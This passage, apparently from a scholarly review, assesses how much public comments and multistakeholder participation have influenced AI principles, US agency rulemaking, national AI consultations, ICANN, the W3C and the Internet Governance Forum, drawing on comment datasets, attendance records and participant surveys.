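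In December 2011, the OECD's governments adopted a formal Council Recommendation based on the same principles. It says much less about intermediaries and omits the communiqué's discussion of how they might help rights holders, which met part of the objection. But the principles still included enforcement, and governments did not withdraw the communiqué. Less than three years later, negotiators in São Paulo could use the communiqué's language on intermediaries as text that governments had agreed, and the wording did not show that civil society had refused to endorse it.

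### Expert groups and the first AI principles

The OECD invited more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities to work on its AI principles. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government representatives then prepared the recommendation, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. Unlike NETmundial, the OECD did not issue a worldwide call for comments on a draft, so anyone not invited had to work through a group member, an advisory body or their own government.

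This makes the influence of outsiders hard to trace. The OECD published an account of the group's deliberations in November 2019, six months after the principles. The account helps to show what the experts proposed as a group, but not which member persuaded the others or what a government said in private. Academics and campaigners in the group may have had more influence than any of the 280 people who commented on the NETmundial draft. The OECD may also have chosen people who already broadly agreed. Choosing the members of an invited group can settle much of the outcome before drafting starts.

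The OECD revised the principles in the same way, mainly through its committees and expert network. Governments updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the rest of the text in May 2024. Their additions included language on misinformation and on overriding or safely shutting down a system that behaves harmfully. Generative AI had become a pressing subject for nearly every government by then, so they would probably have made these additions without outside advice.

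UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts, who finished a first draft in May 2020. UNESCO then collected more than 50,000 comments, and the experts produced a new draft in September. That is over 2,000 comments per expert in about four months, so they must have relied heavily on summaries, as the drafters did at NETmundial.

Forty-eight member states then sent comments, and negotiators agreed on a text in June 2021 after two intergovernmental sessions. UNESCO's member states adopted it that November. Because the public and the governments responded to different versions, the timing of a change helps to trace who influenced it. Public comments could have caused a change made between May and September 2020, although the experts may also have reconsidered on their own. Later changes are more likely to have come from governments.

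Under the adopted recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which goes further than anything campaigners obtained in São Paulo. Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly. Whoever first asked for this wording, it survived a negotiation among governments that practise large-scale surveillance. They risked little by accepting it, because a government can always say its programme is not "mass" surveillance.

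At NETmundial, the OECD and UNESCO, the people who drafted with outsiders had to hand the text to a smaller or more governmental body before it could be adopted. Outsiders therefore had their best chance of influencing the text before the handover. Only at NETmundial could observers watch what happened afterwards. The requests most likely to survive there were for broad principles, single words and language that governments had already accepted. Requests that would have constrained a particular government or organisation, such as ICANN, were less likely to survive.

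## Counting comments against final rules in national consultations

Comparing the drafts of a handful of texts shows how each one changed, but not how often consultation works. US federal agencies have left a much larger record. They publish their proposed rules, the comments on them and the final versions. They usually publish replies to commenters too, because courts expect an agency to answer significant comments. Spangher and colleagues used these records to build DOCKET, a dataset of 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026.

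### How DOCKET links comments to rules

A claim in DOCKET is a short statement that makes sense on its own. When the Department of Homeland Security wanted to exempt a database on insider threats from parts of the Privacy Act, the American Civil Liberties Union objected. A language model divided the group's comment into five claims, including one that the exemption could stop people from seeing or correcting their own records. The model also split the agencies' replies into separate answers.

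The matching programs then linked claims to the proposed provisions they were about, agency answers to the comments they addressed, and claims to similar provisions in the final rule. The researchers had already grouped near-identical comments, so each mass comment campaign counted once. The largest campaign, on a 2017 review of national monuments, produced about 98,000 copies of one letter.

The total of 42.3 million comments overstates the evidence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, received 30.6 million of them through its own website, and the researchers have not yet run the full matching on those. Of the 11.7 million comments on the government's shared website, about 8.3 million had usable text. The results therefore describe agencies that regulate areas such as health, aviation and the environment much better than they describe the FCC,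 the main regulator of the internet.

### What the percentages measure

Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency's answer. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The remaining answers mostly acknowledged a comment or were too unclear to classify. At these rates, about 180 out of 1,000 comments would be linked to an answer, and the agency would agree with about 45 of them and partly agree with about 20.

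The share of comments that agencies answer also depends on which comments one counts. In a subset of 558 rulemakings, agencies answered 54% of the groups of comments that addressed a specific proposed provision, 17% of medium and long comments that were not form letters, and 6.5% of all comments.

To find out whether agencies used commenters' words, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each a comment and a matching provision in the final rule. In 800 pairs the agency had modified a proposed provision, and in 200 it had added one that was not in the proposal.

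| What the final rule did with the comment | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Addressed its concern in other words | 11.8% | 32% |
| Covered the same topic without visible influence, or rejected the suggestion | 77.4% | 42% |

These rates apply only to comments matched to a provision that was modified. In the rulemakings with both a proposal and a final rule, agencies kept 80,246 proposed provisions as they were, modified 12,466 and dropped 70,279. A commenter who persuaded an agency to delete a provision, or to leave it alone, would not appear in the sample. A model that sorted the modifications by type classified 39% as cosmetic or only clarifying a definition, and another 24% as mismatches between provisions on different topics.

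Agencies' answers to comments help show whether the comments caused changes in the final rules. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, the final rule adopted the comment's wording 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency disagreed. This difference makes it less likely that the matches in wording are a coincidence, but an agency may also say it agrees with a comment when it was already planning the change.

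A human reviewer confirmed 80% of the model's labels for borrowed wording, but this is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate than it appears. The reviewer, who saw the shared phrases highlighted, also found borrowed wording in most of the 19 decoys, which the model had put in other categories. The model may have missed real borrowing, or the highlighting may have made the reviewer too quick to see it.

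Even some of the clearest matches between comments and final rules are ambiguous. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be active on any weekday. One commenter argued that it would be in use on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year. That limit may have come from the comment or from the government's own plans.

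A rule on air travel with wheelchairs is better evidence of a substantive change. The Department of Transportation had proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter wanted airlines to warn passengers when a wheelchair was not on board. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes, while they can still get off, whether their wheelchair is on the plane, including whether it was too big or heavy to fit.

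### Do provisions with more comments change more?

Knowing how often provisions change when nobody comments on them would make matched wording easier to interpret. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) compared provisions with and without comments in Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. They matched 70,075 comments to individual obligations in 36 sets of proposed and final rules, and could extract usable obligations from 29 of the sets.

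The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. The comments may explain this difference, but controversial rules may also both attract more comments and change more for other reasons, such as lawsuits or White House pressure. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The data are compatible with a large effect, no effect or a small negative one.

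Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, while the EPA revised more than 6,000. Even if it revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the data had addressed. This is a serious problem for anyone who attributes every difference between a proposal and a final rule to the consultation.

This result may understate how much commenters mattered, however. More than half of the comments the EPA receives consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered text from 1,634 attachments in these rulemakings. Companies and associations often send their detailed requests as attachments, so some obligations that seem to have attracted no comment probably did.

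The EPA was about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters opposed as one they supported. It revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations had both opponents and supporters. If officials were simply counting votes, one would expect opposition to lead to more revisions than support.

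### Why 25 million comments did not mean 25 million arguments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. It received about 25 million comments, most from organised campaigns and some automated or fraudulent, and repealed the rules that December. DOCKET was tested using roughly 1,200 matches between comments and FCC responses, or about one for every 20,000 comments.

The FCC may have considered many arguments that this ratio leaves out, because an agency can answer thousands of people at once with "many commenters argued". Spangher and colleagues found about nine times as many additional matches that the FCC had not cited individually. A million copies of a letter contain the same facts and legal arguments as one copy, so an agency that has to answer significant points can deal with all the copies in a paragraph.

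The number of comments can still show officials and elected politicians how strongly people feel. But it is poor evidence of public opinion when nobody knows how many of the senders are real, and the rulemaking process does not oblige an agency to side with the majority. The information theory would predict this result, but a sceptic could also say that the FCC had made up its mind before it asked. The number of comments does not help to decide between these explanations.

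Large campaigns distort other statistics too. In an earlier version of DOCKET, which left out the FCC, 424 groups of near-identical letters accounted for a fifth of all comments. Campaigns increasingly vary the wording of their letters, so simple checks for duplicates miss some of them.

### Who brings what to the agency

People writing as individuals sent about 7.7 million of the comments in the part of DOCKET that the researchers could analyse. Industry sent about 164,000, labour unions about 5,500 and law firms about 4,000. Industry made mainly economic arguments (63% of its claims) and law firms mainly legal ones (67%), while unions wrote most often about safety. Individuals' claims covered a wider range of subjects, most often the environment and public health.

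Spangher and colleagues see this as support for the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture", in which well-resourced participants dominate rulemaking by supplying technical and legal material that an agency has to deal with. The figures show that companies and law firms write as the theory predicts, but not that agencies gave them what they wanted. Fan and Yao cite earlier research in which business commenters influenced final rules and others did not. They could not tell from their own data whether the EPA treated organisations differently, partly because they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it.

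Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what evidence commenters supply on AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 potential US regulations, including requests for information as well as proposed rules. They then removed submissions shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, as well as campaign letters and supplementary files, leaving 2,664 comments.

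Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, although they should have cited the most if information capture worked through citations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research about eight times as often. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

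Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. That seems right for citations, but a company has an information advantage without citing anything if it alone knows what a safety test would cost. The researchers could not test whether the evidence influenced officials, because many of the 40 consultations have not produced a regulation.

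It is hard to tell whether public comments changed the White House's AI Action Plan. The administration asked for suggestions in February 2025, received more than 10,000 comments and published the plan in July. It released no draft for comment, so researchers can only compare submissions with the finished plan. In January, President Trump had also revoked his predecessor's main order on AI and told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in the field. A company that asked for lighter regulation would therefore appear influential even if officials had ignored its comment. Requests that went against the president's stated policy would be a better test, because the administration was unlikely to grant them without some persuasion.

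### Why Aaronson and Moreno think officials did not listen

The consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared produced a discussion-paper response, a roadmap and a report, none of them binding rules. Australia received 510 responses, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Individuals sent 74% of the American responses but 36% of those that Australia published. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 came from academia and only three from civil society organisations.

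Aaronson and Moreno asked how each government had publicised its consultation, what it had given people to read, who had responded, and whether it could show that it had used the answers. They found weaknesses at each stage and concluded that officials were not really listening. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced its consultation mainly in speeches and an official notice, which were likely to reach people who already followed the subject.

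The US government gave commenters particularly little feedback. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, NTIA head Alan Davidson said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's July report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report.

This is good evidence that officials failed to explain themselves, but weaker evidence that the comments had no effect. Many anonymous respondents strongly supported openly released AI models, and the NTIA's report declined to recommend restricting such models for the time being. The respondents may have influenced that decision, or the agency may already have been leaning that way. Outsiders can't tell which without an account of how the agency used the comments.

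Aaronson and Moreno also criticise all three governments because fewer than 1% of their citizens responded. A low response rate matters if the aim is to learn what the public thinks, but a few dozen well-informed people can be enough to find the mistakes in a draft. In Australia, 1% would have been more than 250,000 responses, and many would probably have been copies, as in the net neutrality case.

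The conclusion fits Australia least well, because its government responded to points from particular submissions, including those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

### California's account of its own changes

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is unusual in listing both the criticisms of its draft and the changes made afterwards. A working group wrote the report at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. It published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them.

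| Subject | What respondents said | Change in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure should have a purpose and a link to accountability | More emphasis on disclosure that is purposeful and leads to action |
| Whistleblowers | The discussion of legal protections needed more work | New references to protection for people who are not employees |
| Computing thresholds | Some called them necessary, others wanted a stronger rejection | Stronger criticism of relying on computing power alone |
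| Incident reporting | Key terms lacked precise definitions | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |

A computing threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Respondents disagreed about these thresholds, so the working group could not have satisfied them all. Its change favoured the critics but still allowed thresholds as a first filter.

The matches between criticisms and changes suggest that the feedback had an effect, but the authors also credit "further review" and the rapid pace of change in AI. They don't say which submission led to which change, and they summarised the submissions anonymously to protect respondents' privacy, so readers can't check whether companies had more influence than campaigners. They say they still disagreed with many of the criticisms, and they treated requests on subjects such as workforce training and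 public research funding as outside their remit.

Still, this is a much better record than Colombia's or the NTIA's, and no court required it. Respondents may have changed the group's advice to the state, but the report was advisory and imposed no duties on anyone.

### What difference the courts make

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US agencies must consider the "data, views, or arguments" that people submit on a proposed rule. Courts have interpreted this as a duty to respond to significant comments and explain the final decision, and they can overturn a rule that lacks a proper explanation. A company or campaign group that spots a serious flaw can therefore threaten the whole rule. It usually has no such leverage over a roadmap, a set of principles or an expert report, where ignoring a comment risks only embarrassment.

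Judicial review gives officials a reason to look for objections they can't answer and to fix the rule before a judge sees it. It may also improve the comments, since a detailed objection is more useful in court than a general complaint. We would therefore expect American rulemaking to respond more to comments than consultations on soft law do.

But agencies that must answer comments don't have to agree with them. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. So the courts probably led agencies to write some of the answers in DOCKET without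 making the agencies any more willing to change the rules.

The comparison with soft law is also uneven because a proposed rule contains exact deadlines, limits and exemptions, so a commenter can ask for a specific change, such as 36 days or a warning before the door closes. The NTIA asked broad questions before it had a draft, which makes it harder for commenters to influence the result and much harder to trace their influence. Separating the effect of the courts from the effect of a precise draft would require comparing binding rules with equally detailed guidance, preferably from the same agency.

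*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how agencies that receive huge numbers of comments have to decide which ones deserve a substantive reply, partly by considering the risk of a lawsuit over procedure. A trade association with lawyers poses that risk more credibly than an individual without them. The duty to answer comments may therefore also encourage officials to read some people's comments more carefully than others'.

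## Participation records and participant surveys at ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum

US agency records mostly cover texts, while the fullest records at ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) cover who attended, who spoke, who commented and how participants felt about it afterwards. The ICANN and IGF records can show whether a process draws on many groups or only a few. To learn about influence from them, a researcher has to connect them to a decision, which is difficult at ICANN and even harder at the IGF because it makes no decisions.

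### How a policy passes through ICANN

Policy on general domain names, such as those ending in .com, begins in ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). The GNSO has separate groups for registries, which run the domains, and registrars, which sell names to the public, as well as for other businesses and noncommercial users. When the GNSO's council wants to look into a problem, ICANN's staff write a report on it, and the council decides whether to set up a working group. The working group publishes its first recommendations, takes comments, and sends a revised version to the council. If the council approves the recommendations, they go to the board, which finds it harder to refuse a policy that most of the council supports.

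The public can comment on the staff report, on the working group's first recommendations and again before the board votes. According to ICANN (2021), anyone may send a submission. Staff summarise the submissions, and the group that opened the proceeding reviews them and proposes what to do next. Someone who joins a working group can therefore help write its recommendations and help decide how to answer objections to them, while someone who only comments has to persuade members who may have spent months negotiating the wording.

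### A hundred thousand messages and four decisions

*Public Participation in ICANN*, by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, was an early attempt to find out whether ICANN's board followed public opinion. It drew on about 100,000 messages from mailing lists and online forums. The researchers chose four board decisions, classified the forum comments on each as for or against, and compared the totals with what the board did.

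| Decision | Forum comments | Other advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should run .biz (2000) | Winning bid: 1 for, 4 against. A rival: 5 for, 3 against | Both bids passed the first technical and financial review | The board chose the less popular bid |
| VeriSign's waiting list for expired names (2002) | In a sample, 23 for and 205 against | The council for domain-name policy recommended rejection | The board approved it |
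| Who should run .org (2002) | Internet Society: 4 for, 2 against. A rival: 18 for, none against | Technical consultants did not put the rival among the leading bids | The board chose the Internet Society |
| The president's plan to restructure ICANN (2002) | None for, 46 against | An advisory group worked out a smaller role for users | The board adopted a modified version |

Palfrey and colleagues concluded that comments for or against a proposal did not correlate strongly with the outcome. They thought the board relied more on its staff and on the supporting organisations, such as the GNSO, than on broad input from internet users. The evidence is better for the staff's influence than for the supporting organisations'. The board overruled the council as well as the public on the waiting list, by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The researchers also had no reliable way to measure participation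 inside the supporting organisations, which they called the most glaring shortcoming of their work.

Their conclusion that the forum comments had no discernible effect on the restructuring is hard to reconcile with their own account. They report that ICANN cited public comments as the reason for adding an advisory committee for ordinary users, a greater public role in nominating directors and a commitment to geographic diversity. Commenters lost on their main point, which was to keep directors elected by users. But if the comments really were the reason for these smaller changes, they still affected ICANN's structure.

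McLaughlin, in *ICANN and the Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking*, replied that the researchers had misunderstood how ICANN works. On this view, the board's job is mostly to ratify policies that informed participants have worked out through debate in the supporting organisations. In three of the four cases the board was applying existing policy to competing bids or to a company's request, and most commenters were predictably partisan. Counting their posts does not measure how informative or persuasive any of them was. McLaughlin suggested studying how ICANN made its rules on transferring domain names between registrars or on expired registrations.

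This is a good objection to the choice of cases. A bidder can easily get 18 friends to post, and a board that picked operators by counting posts would choose badly. But McLaughlin also claimed that nobody had ever expected the forums to attract representative input, while ICANN's page on how to participate listed the forums first. If the forums were a poor way to influence policy, ICANN was sending newcomers to the wrong place. The council had also deliberated on the waiting list and rejected it, which weakens the claim that the board defers to informed deliberation.

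It is hard to tell from the board's votes who had influence. Of the 723 resolutions that Palfrey and colleagues counted, 597 passed without a dissenting vote, and only 10 of ICANN's 42 directors up to then had ever voted against anything. The directors may have agreed with the staff, or the staff may have brought only proposals they knew would pass. Directors whom internet users elected in 2000 voted quite differently from the rest, so how ICANN chose its directors probably affected how much they openly disagreed.

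### How many comments ICANN receives

ICANN's *Public Comment Trends Report* (2019) covers 506 comment proceedings from 2010 to 2018. The median number of submissions per proceeding was between 5 and 7 in most years and rose to 9.5 in 2018. ICANN received two submissions or fewer in 120 proceedings, and none in 33 of those. Nine proceedings with more than 100 submissions each accounted for a quarter of all submissions. These figures exclude three unusually large proceedings, two of which drew more than 11,000 submissions each.

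A consultation that receives few submissions may still involve many people. ICANN's *Public Comment Data Analysis* (2018) points out that a single submission may represent an organisation with hundreds of members who have already debated and voted on it. A working group with six submissions can also read each one several times, so it has less of an excuse for ignoring comments than the drafters at NETmundial, who had a day to read more than a thousand.

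Many of the proceedings that received no comments were about housekeeping, such as amendments to a group's charter. In some proceedings, comments could hardly have made a difference. For example, in 2014 ICANN invited comments on a working group's submission to NETmundial and received none. The comment period closed on 29 April, five days after NETmundial had adopted its final statement.

From 2012 until January 2015, ICANN also tried to get commenters to respond to one another by following each comment period with a separate period for replies. Staff checked the replies received up to mid-2014 and found that more than 77% were ordinary comments that had missed the first deadline. On average, each proceeding produced about one real reply. This is some evidence against the idea that consultations work by persuasion, although people at ICANN do most of their arguing in meetings and working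 groups.

Participation did not measurably increase when proceedings stayed open longer, from an average of 43 days in 2010–2011 to about 51 days afterwards. We cannot tell from these counts how often a comment changed a policy, because ICANN recorded the number of submissions and the length of the comment periods but not what the working groups did in response.

### Looking for power in meeting transcripts

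In *Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance*, van Klyton, Arrieta-Paredes and colleagues (2023) analysed how people talk in ICANN meetings, using about 5.8 million words of GNSO transcripts from 2011 to 2020. By "hegemony" they mean power that works through consent, where weaker groups come to accept an arrangement that favours stronger ones. They expected to find it in three habits of speech: praising participation without offering authority, using technical detail to keep awkward subjects out of view, and celebrating existing arrangements.

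They built their index of hegemony in several steps. First, a program called DICTION counted words from ready-made lists. The list for "satisfaction" includes "thanks" and "welcome", for example, and the list for "levelling" includes "everybody" and "each". The program also calculated a score for "insistence", meaning repetition:

insistence = (number of nouns used at least three times × total uses of those nouns) ÷ 10

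If speakers in a short passage said "registrar" five times and "fee" four times, and repeated no other noun as often, the score would be 2 × 9 ÷ 10 = 1.8.

Next, the researchers picked 13 scores they thought were related to hegemony. They assumed that hegemony was a hidden quantity that several of these scores measured with some error, and estimated it from the strongly correlated ones. They then used 76 observations to see how the resulting index varied with the word scores and with its own value a year earlier. The index rose with satisfaction, levelling and "commonality" (language about shared values) and fell with insistence. Most of these relationships were significant only at the 10% level.

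The index is a weak measure of influence. Van Klyton and colleagues estimated it from word scores and then explained it with word scores, so some of the correlation is built in. A chair who thanks everybody would raise the satisfaction score, and perhaps the index, without controlling the discussion. The researchers also treat insistence inconsistently. They interpret the council's high insistence score as a sign that dominant groups kept the discussion on a few favoured subjects. But they had expected repetition to counter such control by keeping a subject visible, and in their model it lowered the index.

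The researchers found that the council's language resembled that of the registries' meetings more than that of any other group. They infer that registries may lead the council's discussions. That is possible, because registries have a lot of money at stake in domain policy, but the two groups may also sound alike because they deal with similar business. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot test causes, and they did not compare the index with any policy outcomes. A better test would check whether registries got more of what they asked for in years when the council sounded more like them.

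### Who sends people to the W3C

In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted the representatives that organisations had in July 2024 in the groups of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation has the same number of representatives and approaches 1 if one organisation has nearly all of them.

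The index was 0.68 in chartered groups, which admit only W3C members, staff and invited experts, and 0.44 in groups open to anyone. In the chartered groups, 20 of the 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. Only 1.1% of random samples of 397 organisations from the open groups were as concentrated as the chartered groups. Xavier and colleagues suspect that the membership fee favours large organisations and those most eager to influence standards. The difference matters because only working groups, which are chartered, can produce W3C standards, while the open groups mostly develop early ideas.

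Google had 693 representatives across all the groups, about three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. But each organisation has one vote, so the extra people help mainly by following more subjects, writing more text and making a position look popular. Google would also be influential with far fewer people, because it makes the Chrome browser and a web standard achieves little if the main browsers don't support it. A company's market position can give it a reason to send hundreds of people and the power to get its way, so the correlation between attendance and influence may overstate the effect of attendance.

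Small organisations may also have more room for influence than the totals suggest. Xavier and colleagues sorted the larger groups into five broad subjects and found that 91% of the organisations represented in them had more than half of their representatives working on a single subject. A charity focused on accessibility for disabled people can therefore concentrate on the groups working on that subject and ignore those on advertising, where large companies are especially active.

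At ICANN, a few people wrote much of the discussion, but they had much less influence than browser makers. On its online forum, 1% of users wrote 35% of the content, and on one open mailing list, 19 people wrote half of the messages. Many of these heavy posters spent their time insulting each other or writing off topic. Unlike browser makers, they had no power over whether a decision would work.

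### Where to look for the IGF's effects

Because the IGF adopts no negotiated text, any influence it has must appear in what other bodies discuss, in later policies, in national forums that copy it, or in working relations between people who met there. *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), a review by the British nonprofit DNS Research Federation, covers all four. The UK government commissioned it before the UN's decision on whether to renew the forum's mandate. The researchers interviewed 48 people, analysed more than 1,500 documents, and concluded that the IGF had had a "lasting and significant" impact on internet policy around the world.

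The best evidence concerns national and regional forums. Their number grew from 26 in the years up to 2011 to 162 in 2023, although governments had not asked for any when they created the IGF at Tunis. These forums copy the IGF's open format, and the IGF's secretariat recognises one only if its organisers come from at least three stakeholder groups and plan to include the rest. So many similar forums probably would not exist without the IGF. It is less clear whether they change policy. One interviewee said that Uganda's government used the national forum in 2009 and 2010 to present its draft laws on computer misuse and get feedback, but Caeiro and colleagues did not compare the drafts with the final laws.

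The claims about working relations are also believable, because interviewees know whom they met and when. An official from an Arab country recalled meeting people from the same country for the first time at the IGF, and said the network still existed years later. Such contacts may well improve policy, but there is rarely evidence linking them to a particular clause.

The evidence from agendas is more ambiguous. Mentions of community networks, which local people build and run where commercial providers see no profit, first peaked at the IGF in 2018–19. According to Caeiro and colleagues, policymakers and regulators were beginning to consider these networks at that time, so the forum may have been following their interest as much as creating it. The second peak came in 2022, when the IGF met in Ethiopia and several sessions discussed community networks in Africa.

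The boldest claim is about internet exchange points, where networks in the same area connect directly instead of sending local traffic abroad. Africa had 19 of them in 2010 and 53 in 2023, and Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a "key driver" of the growth. They describe how speakers explained the benefits at the global forum, participants discussed funding at regional forums, and national forums brought competing companies together with regulators. But they also mention money from Luxembourg and an EU–Africa trust fund for a programme to build exchange points, and demand for local traffic was also growing. Many of these exchange points might have opened without the IGF, perhaps somewhat later. Comparing countries that had a national forum with similar countries that did not would be more informative than the total for the continent.

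### From an IGF coalition to a Brazilian regulator

One of the claimed effects is better documented than the others. After discussions at the 2015 IGF, participants formed a coalition on community connectivity. Canadian and Swedish development agencies funded early work in 2016, and the coalition produced a manual on community networks as an official outcome. According to Caeiro and colleagues, Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, cited the manual in 2020 when it announced that it recognised such networks.

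This citation is better evidence than the growth in exchange points because it connects a named document to a named public body. It shows that somebody at Anatel knew of the manual and considered it worth citing. Three other things would have to be true for the forum to deserve credit for the decision.

The manual could have changed Anatel's decision only if officials were still undecided when they read it. If they had already made up their minds, they may have cited an IGF document to make the decision look respectable. Internal drafts from before and after the manual reached them would settle this, and interviews with the officials might too.

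The IGF can be credited with changing the outcome only if the forum itself also mattered. The coalition brought together organisations that already supported community networks, and they could have written a manual and sent it to Anatel without a UN forum. An interviewee credited the IGF with giving the subject space and attracting donors, which is plausible, but the interviewee supports the cause.

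The last condition is that Anatel's announcement changed what somebody was allowed or required to do. Caeiro and colleagues name Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico as countries that introduced licences for community networks, which is a more definite legal change than recognition, but they do not report that any regulator in those countries cited a document from the forum. Some of the Latin American rules may be older than the coalition, since the review cites a 2018 study that found enabling rules in seven countries there. The Brazilian case therefore makes it likely that the IGF gave a policy process an argument or a reference, but it does not show that Brazil would have decided differently without it.

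### Who comes back, and in which role

Influence through working relationships depends on participants returning and on others knowing whom they represent. Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021), in *Who do you think you are?*, used the IGF's attendance lists from 2006 to 2019 to study whether participants changed stakeholder roles. They counted 26,935 attendances by 18,968 different people. If they matched the names correctly, at most 7,967 people attended more than once, so at least 58% attended only once.

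Participants' roles are difficult to determine because the IGF's registration form kept changing. In some years the only choices were government, international organisation and "other", and in 2011, 86% of participants registered as "other". Someone could therefore appear to change roles without changing jobs. To correct for this, Tjahja and colleagues reclassified all participants by the purpose of their organisation.

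Their labels matched the participants' own for 98.5% of people who registered as government, but only 57% of those who registered as private sector. Of those who registered as technical community, 36% stayed in that category and about a quarter moved to civil society. Many others ended up in mixed categories because, for instance, a telecommunications company is a business that also builds internet infrastructure. Some participants also listed more than one organisation.

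Civil society made up about a third of attendances and the private sector about an eighth, but these shares depend on how one classifies universities, industry-funded nonprofits and internet companies. This makes it hard to judge balance from attendance counts. If an organiser reserves equal numbers of seats for business and the technical community, some companies may qualify for both.

### What participants say about their influence

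Surveys cover what attendance lists leave out, such as whether people felt heard. Caeiro and colleagues asked their interviewees whether the IGF had had a relevant policy impact for their region or stakeholder group. On a scale from 1 to 5, 70% answered 4 or 5, and the average was 4.3. Support for renewing the forum's mandate averaged 4.9. But all 48 interviewees had extensive experience of the IGF, whereas most people who have attended the forum went only once.

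Suppose 100 people join a process and 40 come to believe they have influence. People who feel influential have more reason to stay, so suppose 32 of those 40 are still there five years later, along with only 15 of the other 60. In a survey of the 47 who remain, 68% would say they feel influential, compared with 15% in a survey of the 53 who left. Even if everyone answered honestly, both figures would be far from the 40% in the original group.

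People who left disappointed can also be wrong about what happened. Someone who wanted to keep elected seats on ICANN's board might say that the user advisory committee was worthless and that the public achieved nothing. Insiders may be tempted to overrate the process, because admitting that it doesn't work would mean that they had wasted years on it. The argument over the Harvard study involved both kinds of people. McLaughlin, who defended ICANN's model, had been its chief policy officer until June 2002. Internet users had elected Karl Auerbach to the board in 2000, and ICANN had since abolished the elected seats. He replied below the article that ICANN's promise of meaningful public participation "remains unfulfilled".

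Accounts of WSIS also varied. Bloem claims that civil society changed the summit's focus, while Souter found that its policy gains were limited. Both can be true, because Bloem's claim is about the summit's tone and Souter's finding is mostly about its policies. The forty key participants interviewed for Souter's study probably include more people who stayed to the end than people who gave up early.

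The most thorough survey of ICANN participants is by Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte, who questioned more than 400 of them and published the results in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021) and a later article on inequality. Respondents had fairly high confidence in ICANN overall. Many also thought that influence within it was unequal, for example by region and language, and saw this as a problem. But those who perceived more inequality did not generally consider ICANN much less legitimate.

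A survey that finds high confidence in an organisation is not evidence that influence there is evenly spread. Participants may accept unequal influence because the domain name system works or because they like the alternatives less, and those who minded most may have already left. Legitimacy is also a separate question from influence, since a person can lose every argument and still consider the procedure fair, or win an exemption and consider it corrupt.

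### Unequal participation and capture

Unequal participation is well documented at both ICANN and the W3C. It makes capture more likely, because a group that is always present can spot an unwelcome clause early and build alliances against it. But unequal participation does not prove that the dominant group changed an outcome, or that the change harmed anyone.

VeriSign's proposed waiting list shows that participation can be a misleading guide to who will control a decision. The service would have let people reserve a domain name in case its owner gave it up, which threatened businesses that already offered something similar. Registrars with a financial stake urged their supporters to post objections. Opponents dominated both the forum and the public meeting, but the registrars still lost.

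VeriSign had also revised its proposal to reflect comments from the intellectual property group of the GNSO's predecessor before the board saw the final version, and that group raised no objection at the public meeting. Perhaps a well-organised group could get a change early on that hundreds of later commenters could not, or it may simply have found a fault in the proposal that VeriSign then fixed.

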